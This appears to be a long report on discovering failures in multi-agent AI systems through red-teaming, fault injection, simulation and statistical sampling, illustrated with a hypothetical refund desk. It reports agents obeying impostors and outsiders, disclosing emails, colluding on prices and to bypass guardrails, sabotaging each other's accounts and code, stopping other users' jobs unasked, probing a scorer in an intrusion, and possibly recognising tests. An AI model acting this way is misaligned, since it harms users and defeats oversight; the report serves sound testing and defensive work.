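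The agents also resisted several attacks, refusing to forge an email's sender, edit stored emails directly, or spread hidden instructions to other agents. They also behaved well in friendly use. One agent taught another to download research papers, and later warned it about a researcher's suspicious requests. The second agent promised to refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no lasting record of the promise in its memory.

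### Which failures needed company

The table sorts the failures by the smallest set-up that would show them, which involves some judgement.

| Smallest set-up | Failures |
|---|---|
| One agent and one user | Replies cut short; endless background programs; overloaded mail server |
| One agent, its owner and an outsider | Disclosed emails; wiped email set-up; acceptance of a false owner; obedience to an outsider's rules; growing concessions; false accusation |
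| Two or more agents | Long pointless exchange; confusion over identity; spread of the outsider's rules; false reassurance |

In the long exchange, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept doing so for about an hour. The identity confusion arose when an agent read its own messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from another copy of itself, and began posting its source code for comparison. The agent with the outsider's rules passed the link to another agent without being asked.

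In one failed attack, a researcher claimed that someone had taken over the owner's accounts. Two agents rightly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the owner's chat account, which a real hijacker would have controlled. Each agent then took false reassurance from the other's agreement. Testing one agent alone would have exposed the poor check, but not how agreement made the agents trust it more.

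Most of the serious damage is in the middle row. Testing a single agent would have revealed those failures, but only if the test included a second person with fewer rights than the owner, because a test with one user can't show whether an agent can distinguish its owner from a stranger. The study is weaker evidence about harm between agents, because people prompted most of what the agents did.

The set-up also made some failures more likely. Shapira and colleagues gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, against the advice that comes with OpenClaw, the software that ran them. The failures involving outsiders are therefore weak evidence of how a carefully configured personal assistant would behave. They are more relevant to the refund desk, whose intake agent has to read messages from strangers.

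The study also shows why logs matter. In their original paper, Shapira and colleagues reported that the exchange between the two agents lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The later web version, which links to the logs, corrects the duration to about an hour. The idea for that test came from another mistake. An owner had shut down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless conversation, but a person had been prompting it every few messages.

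### What a red team overlooks

Testers who focus on attacks can miss failures that need no attacker. An honest customer can trigger the lost condition, and ordinary heavy traffic can cause the retry storm. A two-week test will also miss most slow drift, such as people loosening approval rules over several months.

Red-teaming is also limited by what testers think to try. Researchers knew to try impersonating an agent's owner, and several tried before one succeeded. But few testers would have thought to check whether agents could use a software installation service as a message board, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face intrusion.

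Finding no failures is therefore hard to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly 520 independent tests without a failure favor one failure rate over another twice as high. They favor a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. One reproduced failure, by contrast, is strong evidence that the system can fail in that way, however rare the failure is.

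### Estimating the failures nobody found

A red team's list of findings doesn't show what fraction of the system's failures the team found. A team that reports 12 failures could have found nearly all that exist or one in twenty.

Two teams that work independently can estimate the total with a method that biologists use to count animals, called capture and recapture. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many of a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many defects their inspections missed. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ failures, with m in common, the estimated total is

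N = n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose one team finds 12 failures at the refund desk and another finds 15, with 6 in common. The first team found 6 of the second team's 15, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all failures, the total is 12 / 0.4 = 30. Together the teams found 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 different failures, so about 9 remain undiscovered.

The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. Suppose the refund desk really has 10 easy failures and 50 hard ones.

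| | Number | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Hard failures | 50 | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 60 | 12 | 15 | 6.3 |

The teams would again report 12 and 15 failures with about 6 in common, so the formula would again give about 30. But 39 failures would remain undiscovered, not the 9 that the formula implies. Most of the overlap comes from the easy failures, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. Failures that neither team could imagine don't affect the estimate.

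Tests on real documents support this worry. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used NASA software professionals' inspections of eight documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Estimates of the number of defects were generally too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, the recommended version, which allows for some defects being harder to find, was typically 27% too low. A company with eight testers might therefore get better estimates from four pairs than from two teams of four.

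If only two teams are available, *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends Chapman's version of the estimate, which corrects for small samples. For the refund desk, it gives (13 × 16 / 7) − 1, or about 28.7 failures in total. Chapman's version does not correct for failures that are hard to find, so the lower total is no reason to expect fewer than 9 unseen failures.

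The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on messages and the other on permissions, they will have few findings in common even if each is thorough. The teams may also describe the same failure differently, one as "refund paid early" and the other as "summary omits a condition". Counting that pair as two failures would reduce the overlap to 5 and raise the estimate to 36. The teams should therefore agree on how to match findings before they start, test the same version of the system, and not share results until they finish.

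A company with only one team can plant failures instead. If the team finds 8 of 10 planted failures and 12 real ones, the estimated number of real failures is 12 / 0.8 = 15. Briand and colleagues trace this approach to 1972. They cite the objection that planted defects are often easier to find than natural ones, which again makes the estimate too low.

Sampling ordinary cases, unlike red-teaming, lets a team estimate how likely the next case is to show a new kind of failure. A classic estimate is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If 1,000 typical refund requests produce four types of failure that each appear once, the estimated chance is 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if a team checks it after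 every case and stops testing when it is low enough. The bound requires cases that resemble real use, or a known way to correct for the difference. A red team's findings don't meet this requirement because its testers pick unusual cases on purpose.

### Ordinary roles and damaged messages

Testers in ordinary roles can find failures that attackers overlook, and they don't need to deceive an agent to do it. At the refund desk, one tester could return two expensive items from one order and trigger the split refund. Another could correct a mistake in a second message, and a tester playing the employee could go home without answering an approval request.

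Testers can also use fault injection, in which they deliberately delay, delete, duplicate or shorten a message after one agent sends it and before another reads it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that introduces faults at this point and marks them in the log, so that testers can trace each fault's effects.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this technique in the 29,000-run experiment described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Some runs ended before the fault could reach its target, so they checked each run and counted 15,882 in which it had. About 80% of those runs failed. When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate signal, compared with about a fifth of failures across all faults.

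Agents connected as equals did better than those in a sequence or hierarchy almost only when the fault hit the handover of evidence to the agent that checks or decides. If that message never arrived, their success rate was about 67 percentage points higher. For faults at earlier points, the difference was less than 1 point. Changing how the agents were connected rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

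For the refund desk, the obvious fault to inject is the lost condition, so testers delete "once the shop has them" from the intake agent's summary before the policy agent reads it. If the shop then pays immediately, no later agent caught the omission. The test doesn't show how often the intake agent omits a condition on its own, but the team can measure that separately.

The team should also record what information each agent could access. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the agent had different information in each. If the payment agent could read the customer's own message and paid anyway, it needs better instructions or a stricter check. If it could see only the summary, new instructions won't help until it also has access to the original message.

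### Repetition and automated testers

A failure seen once could be rare or routine, so the team needs to repeat the test to measure how often it occurs. The failure rate depends on the test method as well as the agent. When a researcher reminded the agent in *Agents of Chaos* to follow the outsider's rules, it refused about half the time. After the researcher reworded the rules, sometimes using the agent's own reasons for refusing, it complied in every case. The failure rate was about 50% for someone who asks once and close to 100% for someone who persists. Kaur points out that any measured rate also depends on the scoring rule and on how testers choose cases, so a report should state all of these along with the rate.

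Automated testers make it easy to repeat tests. A language model could play thousands of customers, vary their wording and order histories, and retry attacks that nearly worked. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests judging such a tester by more than its number of findings. Its measures include how many findings recur in independent trials, how many an expert rejects as false, and how much the findings differ from known attacks.

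An automated tester also needs a failure detector that doesn't share the agents' mistakes. For the split refund, ordinary code can add up the payments on each order and flag any total above $500 that no employee approved. For the 30-day rule, it can count the days from the delivery date in the order record. Neither check depends on the model behind the policy and audit agents.

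## Discovering failures by simulation

Many interaction failures can arise from ordinary work in the wrong circumstances, and researchers can simulate both. Without risking customers' money, they can run a month of refunds in an afternoon, repeat the busiest hour with a different model, or remove the notes store.

### The parts of a simulation

A simulation study has five parts, which might look like this for the refund desk.

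| Part | Purpose | Refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Responds to what the agents do and changes over time | Copies of the order records and notes store, and a ledger of fake money |
| Agents | Do the work, with the same models, prompts and tools as the real ones | The four agents, plus scripts or models that play customers |
| Varied conditions | Differ between runs, so that researchers can see what matters | Traffic, message length, number of items per return, model version |
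| Logs | Record what happened and when | Every message, tool call, note and payment |
| Failure detector | Decides whether a run contains a failure | A program that flags any order with more than $500 in unapproved payments |

Each run should be long enough for notes and messages to build up, because an agent's hundredth case can go differently from its first. The simulated customers need the most care. If a language model plays them and always states its conditions clearly in one message, the intake agent will lose fewer conditions than it would with real customers. Old messages from the shop's records, with names removed, are a better starting point.

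### Detecting a failure nobody has imagined

A detector for the split refund takes only a few lines of code because somebody has already described the failure. Without that description, a team could simulate the split refund a thousand times and not discover it, because the ledger would show two permitted payments and each run would count as a success.

People or models can read the logs for anything odd, but some failures, such as the lost condition, look normal in a log. Another option is to check only the final result. The shop could work out from its order records what it owed each customer and when, and compare that with what the agents paid. This would reveal both the miscount and the early payments, even if nobody had thought of their causes. It would miss the split refund, because the shop owed the customer $900 and paid $900.

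A measure can also improve for the wrong reason. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Anthropic measured how many of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the shared project. Agents on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did badly because their changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, but they avoided conflicts by hardly working together. A second measure, the share of each agent's files that other agents had written, distinguished this from better teamwork. Only Sonnet 5 agents did well on both measures. Neither measure would have revealed that all the games were bad (too fast for people to play, for example).

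### Anthropic's experiments

Several of Anthropic's other experiments concern agents that all make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A duplicate name does little harm, but making the same choice is dangerous when each choice uses up a shared resource. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. That figure comes from a single run, so it indicates how bad the problem can get but not how often it happens.

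In another experiment, three to eight agents played a standard pricing game from economics, in which sellers of the same product set their prices and buyers choose the cheapest. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because honest competitors who can see each other's prices may also match them, and Anthropic doesn't report whether prices stayed high. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes price-fixing in a separate auction simulation with three buyers and three sellers. They could send private messages, but their prompts did not suggest coordinating.

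Anthropic also tested whether groups of agents pool what their members know. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each of the decisive facts for the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly.

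In a related test, one agent made decisions based on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that telling agents to be more sceptical would protect them from lies but make them even less likely to listen to the one agent with important information. A team that fixes one problem should therefore rerun the test for the other.

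One experiment gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first, and they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some of the Mythos episodes, one agent locked the others out and later undid the lockout, so a detector that checked only the final state would have missed the sabotage.

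Anthropic doesn't say which results it expected, but its test designs give a good idea of what it was looking for. It built the voting and lying tests to measure specific weaknesses, and the pricing game offers an obvious opportunity to collude. It based the conflicting orders on behaviour it had already seen in real use.

The identical branch names, by contrast, turned up in an experiment about something else, as did a short story called "The Cartographer's Last Commission", which several agents submitted in several runs of a writing workshop although nobody had suggested a subject. Some Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict by holding a speed contest between the three languages, which Anthropic also seems not to have planned for. The agent working in Rust looked for rules that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked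 for. A detector that checked only for a peaceful outcome would count this as a success.

### Separate agents for separate users

A team can also look for unknown failures by giving the same work to a different arrangement of agents and investigating any difference in the results. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) did this for agents that each serve a different person but share a scarce resource. In each of 77 scenarios across four environments, it compared a group of agents with a single agent that served everyone, using up to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the environments.

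| Environment | Measure | Single agent | Team that can communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of added code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients share a full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

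In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent met the request about twice as often as teams did.

The researchers could measure these gaps without listing the ways a team might fail, and they then searched the records for causes. Teams sharing the computing budget or the code queue rarely put the most valuable work first, and with the computing budget many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, the facts about some patients arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end but the team still hadn't booked the patient in time. In the group orders, other agents almost always sent the request to the agent that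 placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

Looking only for a gap in the overall score can miss some failures. Agents on the OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. A detector that measured only the total value of finished jobs would have counted the interference as an improvement and missed the loss to the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

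Paliskara and colleagues also show how to test a fix. They reran failed group orders with and without changes. When only a lead agent could place the order, 47% of the failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. Since agents vary from run to run, many failures disappear on a second try, and testers who don't include unchanged reruns will overestimate how well their fixes work. A lead did help with the computing budget, where telling it to rank jobs by value put teams of four and eight ahead of the single agent.

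The main scores are fairly trustworthy because ordinary code calculated them from the logs. The counts of unauthorised interference are less trustworthy because they depend on a Claude model's judgement of whether the other agent had agreed, and nobody compared those judgements with people's. The researchers also designed the scenarios to create competition, so the gaps don't show how large the problem is in everyday use. Few outsiders will be able to repeat the work at full scale, since running 74 of the scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process).

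### Emergence AI's simulations

In September 2026, the company Emergence AI reported on eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Its main finding, according to *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026), was that agents easily team up to get around safety restrictions. After an earlier study, Emergence concluded that safeguards inside models are not enough and called for stronger guardrails around them, the business news site Verdict reported. Emergence sells agents to businesses, and a company that builds systems around other companies' models benefits if customers believe they need such guardrails. The finding about collusion may well be right, but someone with less to gain needs to replicate it.

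The earlier study is easier to assess because the company released its prompts and logs. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days each. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed them. The agents had jobs, long-term memories and more than 120 tools, received real news and weather, and could change the town's rules if 70% of voters agreed. The towns started out the same but were already diverging in the first week. Some developed stable government, while at least one lost its whole population.

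With only one town for each model, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from luck. A small early event, such as one theft, could make two towns with the same model end differently. Akkil and colleagues also report that agents on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town. This is plausible, but it rests on a single mixed town. If true, it is important because it would mean that testing a model among copies of itself can't predict how it will behave among other models.

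### Searching for likely failures

Most simulated runs of a reliable system contain no failure, so waiting for one to happen by chance can waste a lot of computing time. Failures forced by extreme conditions tend to be uninformative. For example, a simulated oncoming car can always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no software could prevent.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that searches for the most likely way to reach a failure. At each step t, the simulator is in state sₜ and a disturbance xₜ occurs, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement. Let p(xₜ | sₜ) be the probability of that disturbance in that state, and let E be the set of states that count as failures. The method looks for the disturbances x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ that maximise

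p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ ∈ E.

In practice, a learning program chooses the disturbances and receives a score:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding up logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a large reward.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses points according to the "miss distance", a measure of how far the run was from failing. For two aircraft, this could be how close they came to each other.

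The miss distance lets the program learn from runs that don't fail. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system, found the most likely routes to a near-collision, and reported them to the developers. They also describe a version that searches for the most likely sequence of events that makes a new system fail but not the old one. This version would suit a company whose vendor has just replaced the model behind its agents.

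Parts of the method have to change for language agents, whose disturbances are mostly words. Engineers can measure how often strong gusts occur, but it is less clear how to measure the probability of a customer's message. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to single language models, used the probability that the model under attack would itself produce the text, adjusted for length. This favours natural prompts over gibberish, but it measures how likely the model, rather than a customer, is to write the message. A message full of spelling mistakes, for example, may be common in the shop's inbox but very unlikely to be written by the model.

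For the refund desk, the search program would do better to choose events instead of words. The shop can look up how often customers return two items at once or correct themselves in a second message, and the program would use those frequencies as probabilities. A language model would then write the messages.

The agents' own randomness also means the team has to run each promising sequence several times. To reproduce a failure exactly, Lee and colleagues reuse the simulator's random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. Since a hosted language model may give different answers even with the same seed, the team should save every reply and play it back.

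Some failures also lack a natural miss distance. The miss distance for the split refund could be how far the total of unapproved payments on an order is below $500. But for the lost condition, the summary either includes the condition or doesn't, so the program gets little guidance.

Adaptive stress testing still has the detector problem, because someone has to define E before the search begins. It can find unexpected routes to a known hazard, but not an unknown hazard. Even a known hazard can be hard to define well. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a newer learning method found likelier failures with less effort than the earlier one, but lists a tighter definition of the events of interest as future work.

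### Simulating the retry storm

The retry storm suits simulation because it depends on timing, which is hard to work out from a diagram. Suppose the notes store can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 40. If an agent gets no answer within five seconds, it tries again, up to three times. During a sale, traffic rises to 120 requests a second for one minute.

The store falls behind by 20 requests a second, and after 25 seconds it has 500 requests waiting, or five seconds' work. From then on, answers arrive after the agents have given up waiting, so the agents use all four attempts on every question. When the sale ends, the agents have only 40 new questions a second but send 160 requests, so the store can't catch up, even though it could easily handle the normal load.

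More generally, let λ be the normal number of new requests a second, r the number of retries and C the store's capacity. If the store works through abandoned requests as well as current ones, the overload can outlast the burst when

λ < C < λ(1 + r).

| Retries allowed | Requests per second after the burst | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | The store recovers |
| 2 | 120 | The store stays overloaded |
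| 3 | 160 | The store stays overloaded |

Slowness during a sale is normal, so the team's detector should check whether the store recovers within, say, five minutes of the burst ending. If each run stopped when the burst did, the team would never see the failure.

When ordinary code controls the retries, the team can replace the agents with inexpensive scripts and run thousands of variations. It should also run some simulations with the real agents. In Anthropic's queue experiment, the agents wrote their own programs to send requests, which a script with a fixed number of retries would never do.

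Adaptive stress testing might find a more likely cause of failure than a big sale. Suppose a big sale triples traffic in one hour out of 1,000. In 5% of hours, traffic rises by a fifth, to 48 requests a second, and in 4% of hours a backup cuts the store's capacity to 45. Either alone is harmless, but together they start a retry storm that continues after the backup ends. If they are unrelated, they coincide in 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of hours, twice as often as the big sale. The miss distance, which measures how close a run came to failure, could be the five-second limit minus the longest wait in the run.

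The simplest fix is to allow only one retry. The store could also discard requests that agents have abandoned. Random waiting times would spread out the peaks, but they wouldn't reduce the total number of requests.

Adding a second notes store may help less than expected. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which identical agents chose between two services after an outage. Nine agents still had jobs to do, but service A could take only six jobs and service B two. The agents knew that A had just completed a job. In runs where all nine chose A, three failed and B went unused. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 0.81 and B otherwise, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. The refund desk's agents could similarly all switch to the second store at once, so the team should simulate that possibility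 before paying for the store.

### From simulation to real use

A failure can come from the simulator instead of the agents. In Paliskara and colleagues' simulated clinic, the software permanently retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. It did so in 118 of 120 episodes with one OpenAI model when agents couldn't message one another, and 75 later calls went unanswered. The model produced the empty replies, but a real clinic's software might restart the agent. Researchers can check whether the retirement rule caused the failure by changing it and running the episodes again.

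Simulated agents are also often more alike than real ones. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, since they will have different histories and not all of them will be Claude models. That variation is reassuring for a market in which many companies' agents meet, but less so for a company that runs fifty copies of one refund agent with the same prompt, because that is much closer to Anthropic's set-up.

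Simulation results go out of date quickly as models change. Agents running on Opus 4.6 mostly fought over the shared program or never settled, while agents running on Mythos 5 nearly always made peace. A team's scenarios and detectors therefore stay useful longer than its failure rates, because the team can rerun the scenarios and detectors whenever the model changes.

Agents may also realise that they are in a test. Some might then behave better than usual, while others might take risks because they think nothing is at stake. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find out how an automatic scorer worked, which shows that agents can take an interest in how they are being tested. Realistic details should make a simulation harder to recognise. Paliskara and colleagues, for example, gave their agents plausible work files and the prompt from an existing coding tool. Emergence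 World is far less realistic, with tools for hugging, punching and intimidating other residents. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) discusses whether the crime sprees there mean that agents would do the same in the real world. They are weak evidence of that, because business systems rarely give agents tools for physical violence.

Some evidence suggests that failures found in simulations also happen in real systems. Before Anthropic built the experiment, it had seen a conflict in real use like the one over the shared program. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents coordinated through a channel nobody had planned, and collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents roughly 18,000 posts on a public wiki by what seems to have been a different group of OpenAI's agents. However, nobody seems to have compared how often the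 same failure occurs in a simulation and in the system it imitates.

The refund desk could make that comparison in its first few weeks. Suppose the intake agent loses conditions in 2% of simulated messages and 6% of real ones. The team could then run the real messages through the simulation. If the rate rises to 6%, the simulated customers' messages were too easy to understand. If it stays near 2%, the agent is behaving differently in the simulation, and the team should find out why before trusting the other results.

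## How many runs it takes to find a rare interaction failure

A failure that occurs in 2% of runs is easy to find, since 149 runs give a team a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Rarer failures take far more. If a failure has probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

By the same arithmetic, a team that sees no failures in n runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this bound to a service that runs 10,000 times a day.

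| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Failures at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 1 every ten days |

A team with 3,000 clean runs therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly ten failures a day. Showing that a failure happens less than once a day takes about three days' worth of clean runs, and showing that it happens less than once a year takes three years' worth, or 11 million runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability critical for some uses, but plain sampling takes too many runs to measure it precisely.

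The formula also assumes that the failure detector catches every failure. If it catches half of them, finding a one-in-a-thousand failure takes 5,990 runs instead of 2,995.

### Runs that resemble one another

Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and run each one many times. Repeats count for less than new scenarios, because a scenario that can't trigger the failure will pass however often the team repeats it. A version of the formula for correlated judges shows how much less. If n runs consist of m repeats of each scenario, they are worth about

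n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains it as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, and not from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. The table shows the effect when ρ is 0.1.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Worth in independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
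| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 275 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 297 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,579 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

If none of the 3,000 runs in the first row fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1.1%, not 0.1%, and the service could still be failing up to 109 times a day. Repeating each scenario ten times as often would barely lower that bound. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which concerns people's ratings of models, implies that repeats of one scenario can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent runs, or ten in this case.

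Correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a study of eight prediction tasks with 50 runs each. The correlation between runs on the same task was 0.675, so the 400 runs gave about as much information as 12 independent runs.

A team can't estimate ρ from clean runs, because their outcomes don't vary. It has to use a value from a similar but more common failure, and should calculate that value from failures rather than average scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which used 2,160 runs per task, points out that a few very bad runs greatly inflate the variation within a task. This makes ρ look smaller and the runs look more independent. The paper's remedy is to analyse whether a run succeeded at all separately from how well it scored.

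### What repeated runs have found

Some repetition is still necessary because agents are inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets, one for general assistants and one for customer service. They measured an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

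Consistency was low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The researchers had turned off random sampling where the models allowed it. Much of the variation therefore came from other sources, such as rounding errors and the load on the vendor's servers, so a team can't make an agent repeatable just by turning off random sampling.

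The models handled broken tools well but differed widely in how they handled rewordings of the same instruction. If a team can run a scenario only five times, it will probably learn more by wording the instruction differently each time.

The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and each agent worked alone, so the results may not describe current models or teams of agents. Five runs are enough to reveal frequent inconsistency but not rare failures, since an agent that passes all five could still fail 45% of the time.

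### Covering arrays

Many interaction failures occur only when two conditions are present at once, such as a two-item return and a price just below the approval limit. Suppose both are present in 1% of requests, and the refund desk splits the refund in 20% of those. Split refunds would then occur in 0.2% of all requests, so the team would need to test 1,497 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it tested only requests with both conditions, it would need 14 requests for the same chance.

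The team doesn't know in advance which combination to test and can rarely try them all. Ten conditions with three settings each make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. But these contain only 405 pairs of settings, and each run tests 45 of them. A covering array is a list of runs that includes every pair at least once, and for these ten conditions it needs fewer than 20 runs.

With four conditions, nine rows are enough to cover every pair, although there are 81 combinations.

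| Row | Items returned | Price of each | Traffic | Customer's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | $100 | Quiet | Simple |
| 2 | One | $450 | Normal | Has a condition |
| 3 | One | $700 | Sale | Corrected later |
| 4 | Two | $100 | Normal | Corrected later |
| 5 | Two | $450 | Sale | Simple |
| 6 | Two | $700 | Quiet | Has a condition |
| 7 | Three | $100 | Sale | Has a condition |
| 8 | Three | $450 | Quiet | Corrected later |
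| 9 | Three | $700 | Normal | Simple |

Rows 5 and 8 could both produce a split refund. But the nine rows contain only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings. If the intake agent loses a correction only when a customer returns three items during a sale, every row could pass.

The number of runs needed depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger a failure. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that a single condition triggered 67% of the failures in a NASA application. Combinations of up to two conditions accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. In all the applications they studied, no failure needed more than six. They warn that testing only pairs of conditions may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

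NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* is too optimistic for language-model agents when it calls testing every combination of four to six conditions "effectively exhaustive". The evidence comes from ordinary software, whose inputs testers can list, but they can't list every message a customer might send to an agent. A covering array also includes only the conditions that somebody thought of.

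Testing agents also requires running each row more than once. Ordinary software usually does the same thing every time, so one run per row is enough. But if an agent fails on 20% of the runs of a row, a single run will miss the failure four times out of five. Running each row 14 times raises the chance of seeing the failure to 95%, which takes 126 runs for nine rows or 266 for 19. If the agent fails on only 1% of that row's runs, the same chance requires 299 runs per row.

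The team should also check which parts of the system the runs reached. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a system as a graph of agents and tools, and measures how many of the links between them the tests exercised. It warns that task success is a poor guide to this coverage. At the refund desk, a thousand correct refunds below $500 would not test the link to the employee.

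### Importance sampling

A covering array gives rare and common combinations similar weight, so the share of its runs that fail isn't the failure rate customers will experience. The same is true of what Pan and colleagues call accelerated testing, which concentrates on heavy use, difficult inputs and faulty tools. Importance sampling also makes risky cases more common in the test, but it corrects for this by weighting each result according to how likely the case is in real use compared with the test.

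Suppose two-item returns make up 2% of real requests but half of 1,000 test requests. Each two-item result gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. If 50 of the two-item runs fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate for real requests is 50 × 0.04 / 1,000, or 0.2%. At that rate, 1,000 randomly chosen real requests would produce only two failures on average.

This works for rare inputs whose frequency the shop can look up, but rare responses to the same input are harder to handle. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

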